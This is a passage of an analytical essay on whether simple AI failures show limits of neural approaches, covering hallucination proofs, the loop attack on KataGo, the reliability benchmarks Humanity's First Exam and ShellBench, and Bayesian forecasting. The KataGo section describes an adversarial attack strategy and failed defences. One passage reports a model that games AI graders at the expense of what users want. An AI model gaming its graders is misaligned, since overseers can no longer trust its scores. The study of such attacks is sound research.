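Now suppose we want it to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A hallway light with a switch at each end works like this. The four possible inputs give four requirements:

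- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights meet all four requirements, so training cannot find any that do.

Adding one hidden layer between the inputs and the output removes the limit. One hidden unit can output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which happens when at least one input is on. Another can output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which happens only when both are on. The output unit then subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is greater than 0.5.

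| x₁ | x₂ | At least one on | Both on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert also studied perceptrons with far more than two inputs. These perceptrons start with fixed detectors, each of which covers a set of squares in a picture. They proved that such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black squares is odd only if at least one detector covers the whole picture. A perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small patch will therefore fail at this task on a large enough picture, however many detectors it has.

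Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could get round such limits, but nobody had a good way to train them. They guessed that extending the work to more layers would be sterile, and called for research to test this. Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, though historians disagree about how much it contributed to the field's decline. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train hidden layers, and their group used it on problems including exclusive-or. The theorem still holds, but it applies to a device that hardly anyone would now use for such a task.

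### Proofs that cover every computer

Several recent papers offer proofs that language models will always make some errors. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination broadly, as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one. They assume that a computer can calculate the model's answers, that the model learns from questions paired with correct answers, and that each question has exactly one correct answer. They prove that for any such model, there is a computable set of correct answers for which the model gets infinitely many questions wrong, however long it is trained.

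The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, with every stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and list all the questions. Then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Here is the start of such a list with invented answers:

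| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | no |
| Model B | yes | yes | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| "Correct" answer | no | no | yes |

Each model now gets at least one question wrong. To make each one fail infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of more and more models. For the hundredth question, it differs from the answers of all the first hundred models. Such an answer always exists because an answer can be any piece of text.

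This proof rules out a machine that can learn every conceivable subject without error. It defines the correct answers solely to contradict the models, so it doesn't identify any question about medicine or history that a model must get wrong. A computer could still be perfectly right about any one computable subject.

The proof also assumes nothing about language models except that a computer can calculate their answers. It applies equally to expert systems and to any design that might replace neural networks, so it is no reason to prefer another approach. It applies to people too, if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers.

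Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information about the correct answers from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. Giving the model a calculator helps less, because the two together are still a computable system, and someone could construct a new set of "correct" answers that this system gets wrong. A model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, but once it answers a question it hasn't seen, the same construction can make that answer wrong.

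A model can also fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never fail in use. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many wrong, but a user would see an error only about once in a million tries.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that one training method can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. The method needs enough training data, all of it correct and drawn from the same mix of questions that users will ask. They argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

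Their proof doesn't provide a practical training method either. The method it uses memorises the answers to all sufficiently short questions and returns a blank for the rest. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of 20 characters, far more than anyone could collect answers for. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this method for the rebuttal. We can't infer much from either theorem about the error rate of a real chatbot.

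### Programs that never stop, and facts without a pattern

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make the broadest recent case that larger language models will run into fundamental barriers. Part of it repeats the diagonal argument. (Their proof that every model fails infinitely often has a slip. It relies on the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model is contradicted only once. Xu and colleagues' version doesn't have this problem.)

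Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, the task of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Mohsin and colleagues assume that a model must answer yes or no about each program, and prove that it will be wrong about infinitely many. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could put the right answers for those in a table, consult the table first and use the model for everything else. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

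This theorem applies to every computer, and no person is known to have a method that works for every program. Adding a code interpreter to a model doesn't help, because the result is still a computer. A model could avoid false answers by running the program for an hour, then answering "yes" if the program stops and "I don't know" if it doesn't. This isn't a solution in the theorem's sense only because the theorem requires a yes or no answer for every program. Particular cases can also be settled. For example, the proof that Alpöge found with Claude shows that a program searching for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis will never stop.

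A third argument is closer to what users experience. Some facts, such as the birthdays of a million strangers, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them and has to have seen them. Mohsin and colleagues give a formula for the number of examples this requires, but its result must be too high because it grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. Someone drawing at random from a million facts will have seen all of them after about 14 million draws on average, and could then recite them perfectly. The basic idea is still sound, but it applies to people as much as to models, and both can avoid errors by looking the birthday up or admitting that they don't know.

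Current tests reward guessing over answering "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues point out that most widely used ones, including the difficult science test GPQA, give no credit for that answer. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining scores nothing. If developers train models to do well on such tests, the models will learn to guess. That would be a limit of the system rather than the approach, and developers could change it by scoring answers differently.

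### The loop that beats Go programs

Several serious attempts have failed to remove a simple weakness from programs that play the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

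KataGo is stronger than any human player in ordinary games. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start. Some analysts had thought a player might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and Shin was not confident he could win consistently with two.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a way to beat superhuman Go programs without playing at their level. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo until the attacker won 97 percent of games, with KataGo using 4,096 search visits per move. Amateurs beat the attacker in normal play. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned its strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack could still succeed when KataGo used 10 million visits per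 move.

A player captures a group of stones in Go by filling every empty point next to it. To use the strategy, a player builds a small safe group, lets the program surround it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surrounds the ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post on how to play the strategy, describes the program as making the slightly lazy moves of a player who is far ahead instead of trying to save the ring. By the time it responds, the ring is lost. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network learned a way of counting empty points that works for branching groups but fails when the stones form a loop.

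In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Wu had already put the first in place by adding positions with loops to KataGo's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's older type of network was causing the weakness. The table gives results for new or adapted attackers, except in the first row. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary.

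| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on loops | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a freshly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
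| The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's loop training stopped the original attack completely, and the freshly trained attacker in the table almost always lost once KataGo searched more. But an attacker could usually win again with a slightly different loop, and developing the new attack took much less computation than the defence had. The loops look much alike to a person, and a novice can learn to deal with them from a short explanation.

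The researchers also found an unrelated weakness. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones in a position where it would normally recapture, even though a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. An attacker exploiting this won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Commenting on a forum post about the study, also titled *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that the network's predictions for these positions don't change when the rule changes. The rule hardly ever matters in such positions, so training has done little to teach it to the network.

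Wu's explanation for the loops is that they seldom occur when KataGo plays itself, they come in an enormous number of varieties, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. The 15-puzzle model had much the same problem with a board one move from solved.

In August 2026, KataGo switched its main training run to transformer networks, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. We don't yet know whether loops still beat them, but the vision transformer's losses suggest that changing the design won't be enough by itself to prevent this.

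This case partly supports the toy objection and partly undermines it. KataGo fails at something a novice can learn in minutes, and the failure is not a slip or a matter of wording. But it would have been plainly wrong to conclude from this that KataGo can't really play Go, or that its approach would never beat professionals. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from learning through self-play, since programs with different networks share it. They think that training on a much larger variety of attacks, or against many different opponents, might remove it. So it may be a limit of self-play and not of neural networks.

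### Marks of a real limit

A proof is the best evidence that a limit is real, if its assumptions fit the system people actually use. The perceptron theorem fitted the single-layer perceptron exactly. The TC⁰ theorem fits a transformer that has to answer at once, but not a reasoning model that can write out thousands of steps. It also helps to check whether the same proof applies to people or ordinary software. If it does, the limit may be real, but it can't explain why a model fails at something a child can do.

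Without a proof that a limit belongs to the approach, the evidence has to be that the failure persists across models. A failure in one model is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if larger models fail too, although the inverse scaling results show that performance can start to improve just beyond the largest model tested. It is stronger still if systems with different designs share the failure, as several Go programs did.

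The hardest of these tests is whether a failure persists after someone deliberately tries to fix it. Many simple failures last for years because nobody has a reason to fix them, and clock reading improved quickly once somebody measured it. KataGo's developer knew about the loops, wanted to fix the problem and could train on as many examples as he liked. When a failure persists despite that kind of effort, on new examples as well as the famous ones, it is reasonable to suspect the method.

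A real limit may matter only in some uses. Someone who reviews ordinary games with KataGo will rarely encounter a loop, but someone who bets on it against an opponent who has read about the attack could lose every time.

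## Reliability, usefulness and the charge of hype

A system can disappoint its users without having reached any limit of its approach. If a delivery company loses one parcel in twenty, its drivers know how to deliver parcels, but customers can still complain if it advertised reliable delivery. Likewise, a critic can drop the forecast in step 5 of the toy objection and still argue that the system is overhyped. Whether it is overhyped depends on how often present models fail at easy tasks, how much harm those failures do, and what people have said the models can do.

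### Right once and right every time

Researchers can score repeated attempts at a question in two opposite ways. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The score pass^k, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a test of simulated customer service, is the chance that all k are right. If a model has the same chance p of being right on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

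pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds at a task 90 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99 percent, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is about 66 percent. Pass@4 is the relevant measure when something can pick out the right attempt, and pass^4 matters when nobody will check the answer before acting on it.

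The scores also depend on how a model's errors are spread across questions. Suppose one model has a 90 percent chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, while another always answers nine of them correctly and never the tenth. Their average accuracy is the same, but the second model scores 90 percent on both pass@4 and pass^4, which is lower than the first model's score on pass@4 and much higher than its score on pass^4.

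### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to measure this kind of consistency on elementary questions. Kelly and colleagues collected posts on X and Reddit that mocked new models' mistakes, drew up a list of basic skills from them, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable by common sense or perception, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a leading model. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

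The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Of the families, 79 include pictures and 57 are text only, and Google keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

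The test covered 18 models and grouped its prompts into families of four. A model passes a family only if it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent of answers right on a single try and gave at least one right answer in every family, but they passed only 85.8 percent of families on average, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

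GPT-6.2 Astra scored best, with 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent on the strict score. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 percent of families and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent. The weakest model passed 18.6 percent, although it too gave at least one right answer in almost every family.

These figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because every original question had already fooled some model. The selection may also have affected the ranking. Of the five models that screened the questions, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. OpenAI's models took the first two places on a single try. If successive models from one company share weaknesses, the test contains more questions that suit OpenAI's models. The results are likely to date quickly, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant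 progress on the test within six months and invites the public to submit harder questions.

People did less well on the test than its name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four people answered each original question correctly, and that they averaged 90.8 percent. With four people, each of these questions must have scored either 75 or 100 percent. So if the average covers the same questions, more than a third of them had one wrong answer.

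The best models did better than that on a single try, though their test set included the variants. People who miscount mugs may well be inattentive, and most would probably get the number right if they looked again. A fair comparison on the strict score would still require people to answer all 16 times, and they might not pass 92.4 percent of families.

### Scattered slips and stubborn errors

If a model is right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 16 answers in a row right is 0.98^16, or about 72 percent. At 96 percent accuracy, the chance is 52 percent. The top five models did much better than this, so their errors must cluster on particular prompts or families.

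GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2 percent of answers wrong, or about 0.35 in every 16. All of these errors must be in the 7.6 percent of families it failed.

| | If errors were independent | GPT-6.2 Astra's results |
|---|---|---|
| Families with all 16 answers right | 70% | 92.4% |
| Wrong answers in an average failed family | 1.2 | 4.6 |

A model that missed one of the four versions every time would give four wrong answers in the family, and a model that got each version wrong three times in ten would give about five. The averages are not enough to distinguish these cases, but neither looks like a rare slip that could happen anywhere.

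When errors recur on the same prompts, something in those prompts is probably causing them, such as a detail the model can't detect or a phrase that misleads it. In the long lists of moves for the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, small random errors explained much of the failure. Clustering alone doesn't identify the cause, since any test that mixes easy and hard questions will produce some clustering.

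Kelly and colleagues classed 73 percent of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23 percent. Only 58 percent of the prompts include a picture, so prompts with a picture produced, on average, at least about twice as many errors as prompts without one.

Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning effort helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. That makes sense if the image encoder is part of the problem, because more reasoning can't restore a detail the encoder has dropped.

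Clustered errors also limit the value of repeated attempts, because taking the most common answer corrects occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more likely. Suppose a model answers a question five times and gives its most common answer. If each attempt has a 98 percent chance of being right, the final answer will be right 99.99 percent of the time. If each attempt has only a 30 percent chance and the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails, the final answer will be right 16 percent of the time.

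### What happens over many steps

Low error rates matter more when a task has many steps and each relies on the one before. Rojas warns that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. If errors are independent and nobody checks the work, the chance of finishing falls below half at 17 steps for a model that gets each step right 96 percent of the time, and at 35 steps for one at 98 percent.

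Checking each step greatly reduces errors. In the table below, each attempt at a step succeeds 98 percent of the time. The last column adds a check after every step that catches nine errors in ten and never raises a false alarm. The model redoes any step that fails the check until it passes. A step then ends correctly with probability 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1), or about 99.8 percent.

| Steps | No errors, without checks | No errors, with checks |
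|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 36% |

The check lets the chain run about ten times as long with the same chance of success, and a nearly perfect check lets it run much longer still. If the Riemann proof had contained one error in every million lines, it would have had about 17 errors, and Lean would have rejected it. Mathematicians can use a model that makes mistakes on such a project because a mistake only means another attempt. The same applies to the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 completed in 30 hours during testing, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

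The table assumes that when the model redoes a step, its chance of success doesn't depend on the earlier failure. With stubborn errors, the same model often fails again in the same way. The check is still useful because it stops the work at the bad step, so a person can take over. But if the same model does the checking, it may approve the error for the same reason it made it.

It can also help if errors are concentrated in certain steps. A chain made up entirely of steps the model never gets wrong can run much longer than the model's average accuracy suggests. But if every job includes a step the model always gets wrong, every job will fail. A company that wants to automate a job therefore needs to know which steps fail, and it can't learn that from an overall accuracy of 98 percent.

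Office work and household errands rarely have an automatic checker like Lean. ShellBench, a test from November 2026, gives agents (models that carry out tasks with software) a set of emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them out of date or fraudulent. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, ShellBench's designers drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents and ran every task three times. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. If errors were independent, an agent would need to succeed on almost 80 percent of single runs to complete half of the tasks all three times.

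Some of the failures would have been serious. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 percent of cases. In another, they overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5 percent of the time. About a tenth of the attempts that produced the right result broke a safety requirement, so a user who checked only the result would have missed the problem.

Scores also depended on the software around the model, called the harness, as they did in ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent in one harness and 38.1 percent in another. ShellBench did not test the companies' own consumer products, which may do better or worse.

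### When a failure rate of more than half is good enough

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. A project counts as a success if the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

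Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects. Whether that makes it useless depends on what it costs to find out. Suppose a freelancer charges H for a project, an agent's attempt costs a, and checking the result costs c. A client who tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer if the work isn't good enough, pays on average

a + c + (1 − p) × H

where p is the agent's chance of success. Trying the agent first saves money whenever p × H is greater than a + c. The table uses invented prices, with $600 for the freelancer and $20 for the agent, and assumes that the check always gives the right verdict.

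| Agent's chance of success | Average cost if checking costs $50 | Average cost if checking costs $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $655 | $905 |
| 41.3% | $422 | $672 |

Hiring the freelancer straight away costs $600. At these prices, trying the best agent of 2025 first would have wasted the client's money, while trying Fable 5.2 first saves nearly a third of the $600 if checking its work takes little effort. If checking takes half as much effort as the job itself, Fable 5.2 isn't worth trying either, even though the quality of its work is the same.

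In these results, performance on easy questions is also a poor guide to usefulness. Fable 5.2 leads these figures for paid work, but it failed more than a quarter of the families in Humanity's First Exam.

More output doesn't necessarily mean more finished products. According to a September 2026 article from MIT's Sloan business school, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

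A simple model shows how both figures could be right. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the work on a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while design, review and testing take as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8)

This comes to 1.3 when s is about 0.36, so a nearly threefold gain in coding would produce 30 percent more releases if coding were a little over a third of the work. The real figures may not fit together this neatly, because 180 percent is the largest effect the study found and more activity isn't the same as faster work. Reviewing AI-written code may also take longer than reviewing a colleague's. Still, 30 percent more releases is a large gain by the usual standards of business software, though it would disappoint anyone who expected 180 percent.

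### The slow path to dependable use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish new methods from the products people build with them, and both from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came only after owners had redesigned their buildings and the work inside them.

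Reliability is one reason they expect delays, particularly where errors can hurt people. They describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They think a company can't judge from a benchmark score whether a system will be dependable in use, and has to learn in practice where it fails, usually while still running the old process alongside it.

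A Princeton leaderboard scores agents' consistency separately from their accuracy. On GAIA, a question-answering test for general assistants, accuracy rose from 46.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.2 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while consistency rose only from 0.70 to 0.75 out of 1. Consistency improved more on a test of simulated airline customer service, from 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The accuracy and consistency scales aren't directly comparable, but these agents' capabilities evidently improved faster than their predictability.

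This argument differs from the toy objection because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the methods work and will keep improving. But they would expect a model that proves theorems to fail at office errands for some time.

The obvious reply is that people can already use a system for whatever it does well, even if it isn't dependable at everything, provided they can catch its mistakes easily. Search engines returned many useless pages from the start, but people still found them useful because they could reject a bad result at a glance. Similarly, programmers can check a system's code by running tests, and mathematicians can check its proofs with Lean. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent on freelance projects in little more than a year also suggests that the range of such uses can widen quickly.

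Checks work less well against a system that has learned to satisfy them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user is asking for. He still calls it highly useful when someone can arrange the work so that it doesn't require this kind of judgment. The same model came first in Humanity's First Exam, whose questions all have a definite answer and leave little doubt about what the user means.

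The two sides disagree more about how much work can be checked easily and reliably, as a proof or a program can, than about present systems. A user can check the amounts of bill payments in a minute. Checking medical advice or a legal strategy may take an expert nearly as long as doing the work, and mistakes may not show up for years. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow path looks more likely for work that is this hard to check.

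### Overhyped compared with what?

Calling something overhyped means that people have claimed more for it than is true, so anyone who makes the charge should identify the claim they dispute. A simple failure is much stronger evidence against some claims than others. Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. A miscounted coffee mug is no evidence against this, because the claim is about the model's best subjects. If a company told customers to let an agent pay their bills unsupervised, the ShellBench results would be a good reason to call that hype.

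Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about that time. He added that "it might be about this model". Live Science describes AGI as AI that can learn and reason like humans.

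There is real evidence for the claim under that description. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, at least with the harness that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize replied that mastering the test isn't proof of AGI, because the test's puzzles are closed and predictable and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

Many people take AGI to mean a system that can do most of the work people do, and on that reading the claim was plainly premature, because the same model matched professionals on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. Brockman hedged the claim and didn't say which test would settle it, so critics have some reason to complain that it is hard to refute. But that complaint is about the wording and is not evidence of what Astra can or can't do.

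Much of the quarrel over hype comes from confusing pass@k with pass^k. An enthusiast sees a model do something remarkable once, which is evidence about pass@k, and promises that customers can rely on it, which is a claim about pass^k. Critics who call a model a toy make the opposite mistake when they treat its inconsistency as proof that it lacks the ability.

The word "toy" describes the agents in ShellBench fairly well if it means a product that people shouldn't let manage their bank account without supervision. But Carlini used the word for early language models to mean a product with no practical value, and that doesn't fit a system that completes two in five paid projects to a professional standard.

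## How much a failure should change a forecast

Suppose an AI agent forgets to pick up a child from school. The problem may be limited to that system, with a dependable successor in three years, or agents built this way may always make such mistakes. The mistake helps a forecaster decide between these possibilities only if it is more likely under one than the other. If it is about equally likely under both, it should hardly change the forecast, however silly it looks.

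### From an even chance to 51 percent, or to 89

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. In its odds form, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(F | approach) / P(F | system)

The odds are the probability of a limit in the approach divided by the probability of a limit in the system alone. P(F | approach) is the probability of seeing the failure F if the approach is at fault, and P(F | system) is the probability of seeing it if only the system is at fault. The figures in both cases below are illustrative.

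Suppose a critic spends an afternoon looking for mistakes in a system and finds one. Since every current model has weak spots, the chance of finding one is 0.99 if the approach is at fault and 0.95 if only the system is. The ratio of these chances is about 1.04, so someone who was 50 percent confident that the approach is at fault should move to 51 percent.

Now suppose a failure has survived larger models, new input formats, written steps, tools and a deliberate attempt at repair. The chance of it surviving all of these is 0.8 if the approach is at fault and 0.1 if only the system is. Even odds that the approach is at fault therefore become 8 to 1, or 89 percent. The 0.8 is below 1 because a real limit can seem to disappear, for instance when the answers are in the training data. The 0.1 is above 0 because people may not yet have thought of the change that would work.

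| Starting probability of a limit of the approach | After the critic's afternoon | After the failure that survived every change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 51% | 89% |
| 80% | 81% | 97% |

The evidence from many weak failures can be multiplied together only if each failure provides new information. If it did, fifty failures from such afternoons would be worth as much as one that had survived everything, since 0.99/0.95 multiplied by itself fifty times is about 7.9. But once the first hour has shown that the model has weak spots, a critic who keeps looking will find more of them whichever hypothesis is true, so the fiftieth failure should barely change the forecast.

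Finding no mistakes in an afternoon would be much more informative. On the same figures, the probability of that result is 0.01 if the approach is at fault and 0.05 if only the system is, so the probability that the approach is at fault would fall from 50 percent to 17 percent.

### Which failures and successes people get to see

A forecaster also has to consider how an example became known. Suppose one model gets one question in ten wrong and another gets one in ten thousand wrong. If a million people each ask one question, the first model makes about 100,000 mistakes and the second about 100. Perhaps only the ten funniest from each model spread on social media, so the two could look equally unreliable there.

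Companies, by contrast, choose successes to publicize. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes AI systems producing hundreds of important mathematical results as side projects that "hype up future model releases". If a company tried a thousand open problems and solved ten, its announcement could read the same as if it had tried only those ten. The ten correct proofs would show that the system can solve such problems, but not how likely it is to solve the next one. Similarly, a screenshot of a mistake shows that a model can fail, but not how often.

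One remedy is to choose the task before anyone knows the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, makes this argument about the Riemann hypothesis in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. After earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to suit it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and according to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 a week before it was proved. Critics can also name the tasks first when they look for failures, as Carlini asked them to.

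The way designers choose test questions can also skew scores. Many tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, include only questions that models got wrong when the test was made, so the first scores make the models look worse than they usually are. Later scores then exaggerate the speed of progress because the first ones were low by design. Designers also tend to avoid tasks that software can't grade, which excludes much of ordinary office work. Readers of such a test can therefore underestimate how well models handle easy questions when scores are low, and overestimate how well they can do jobs when scores rise.

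### Tests that separate the explanations

The evidence is stronger when someone changes one thing and the two hypotheses predict different results. The table gives a test for each cause that experiments have examined, and also for chance, the simplest explanation.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Prediction if the system is at fault | Prediction if the approach is at fault | What would count against the suspected cause |
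|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Ask the same question many times | Right answers are common | Right answers are no more common than with guessing | The same wrong answer nearly every time |
| Size of the model | Use larger models with the same design and data | Errors keep getting rarer | Errors level off | A smaller model of the same family passes |
| Input format | Give the same content in another form | The model passes in the new form | It fails in every form | It copies the input correctly and still fails |
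| Room to compute | Allow written steps | It passes, and longer problems take more steps | It fails with any number of steps | It fails even when the problem takes only one step |
| Tools and memory | Add general-purpose code or notes | It passes on unfamiliar tasks too | It can't work out what to do with the tool | Only a harness built for that task helps |
| Wording | Ask more plainly, in words chosen beforehand | It passes on new questions of the same kind | No fair wording helps | The new wording helps only with the original question |
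| Training data | Add examples, then test on new pairs of questions | It gets both questions in a pair right | Every new variety needs its own examples | Many new examples leave the score unchanged |

One such test rarely settles whether the approach or only the system is at fault. The second illustrative case involved five changes. Suppose each had a 37 percent chance of removing the failure if only the system was at fault, and about a 4 percent chance of seeming to remove it if the approach was at fault. Starting from an even chance that the approach is at fault, one change that made no difference would raise the probability only to about 60 percent. If all five made no difference and the tests were independent, it would reach 89 percent. In practice it would be somewhat lower, because written steps and a code interpreter overlap in giving the model more room to work.

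### Looking for the answer inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a network formed the right answer internally but failed to give it. They usually use a probe, a simple formula that they fit to the network's internal numbers to read off a particular fact.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues asked seven open models to count the words in bracketed lists of three to 15 words. On one set of lists, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was right every time for ten-word lists but only 5 percent of the time for 11-word lists. When the researchers supplied the first digit of 11, the model gave "2" an 88.5 percent chance of coming next, which would make the answer 12.

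The researchers then fitted a probe to each model's activations just before it answered. On lists the models had miscounted, the probes recovered the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for probes fitted to shuffled answers. So the activations usually contained the correct count, but something late in the network replaced it with another number.

The experiment is evidence for a limit of the system. If networks of this kind couldn't count a list at all, there should have been no correct count to read. The experiment is also evidence against tokenization as the cause, because all seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens.

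A probe can mislead if it computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this problem for sums, where a probe might read the two numbers and learn to add them. Its results suggest that the probes were not simply doing that, but it does not claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer. Ait Hou and colleagues' probes did not work for counts outside the range used to fit them.

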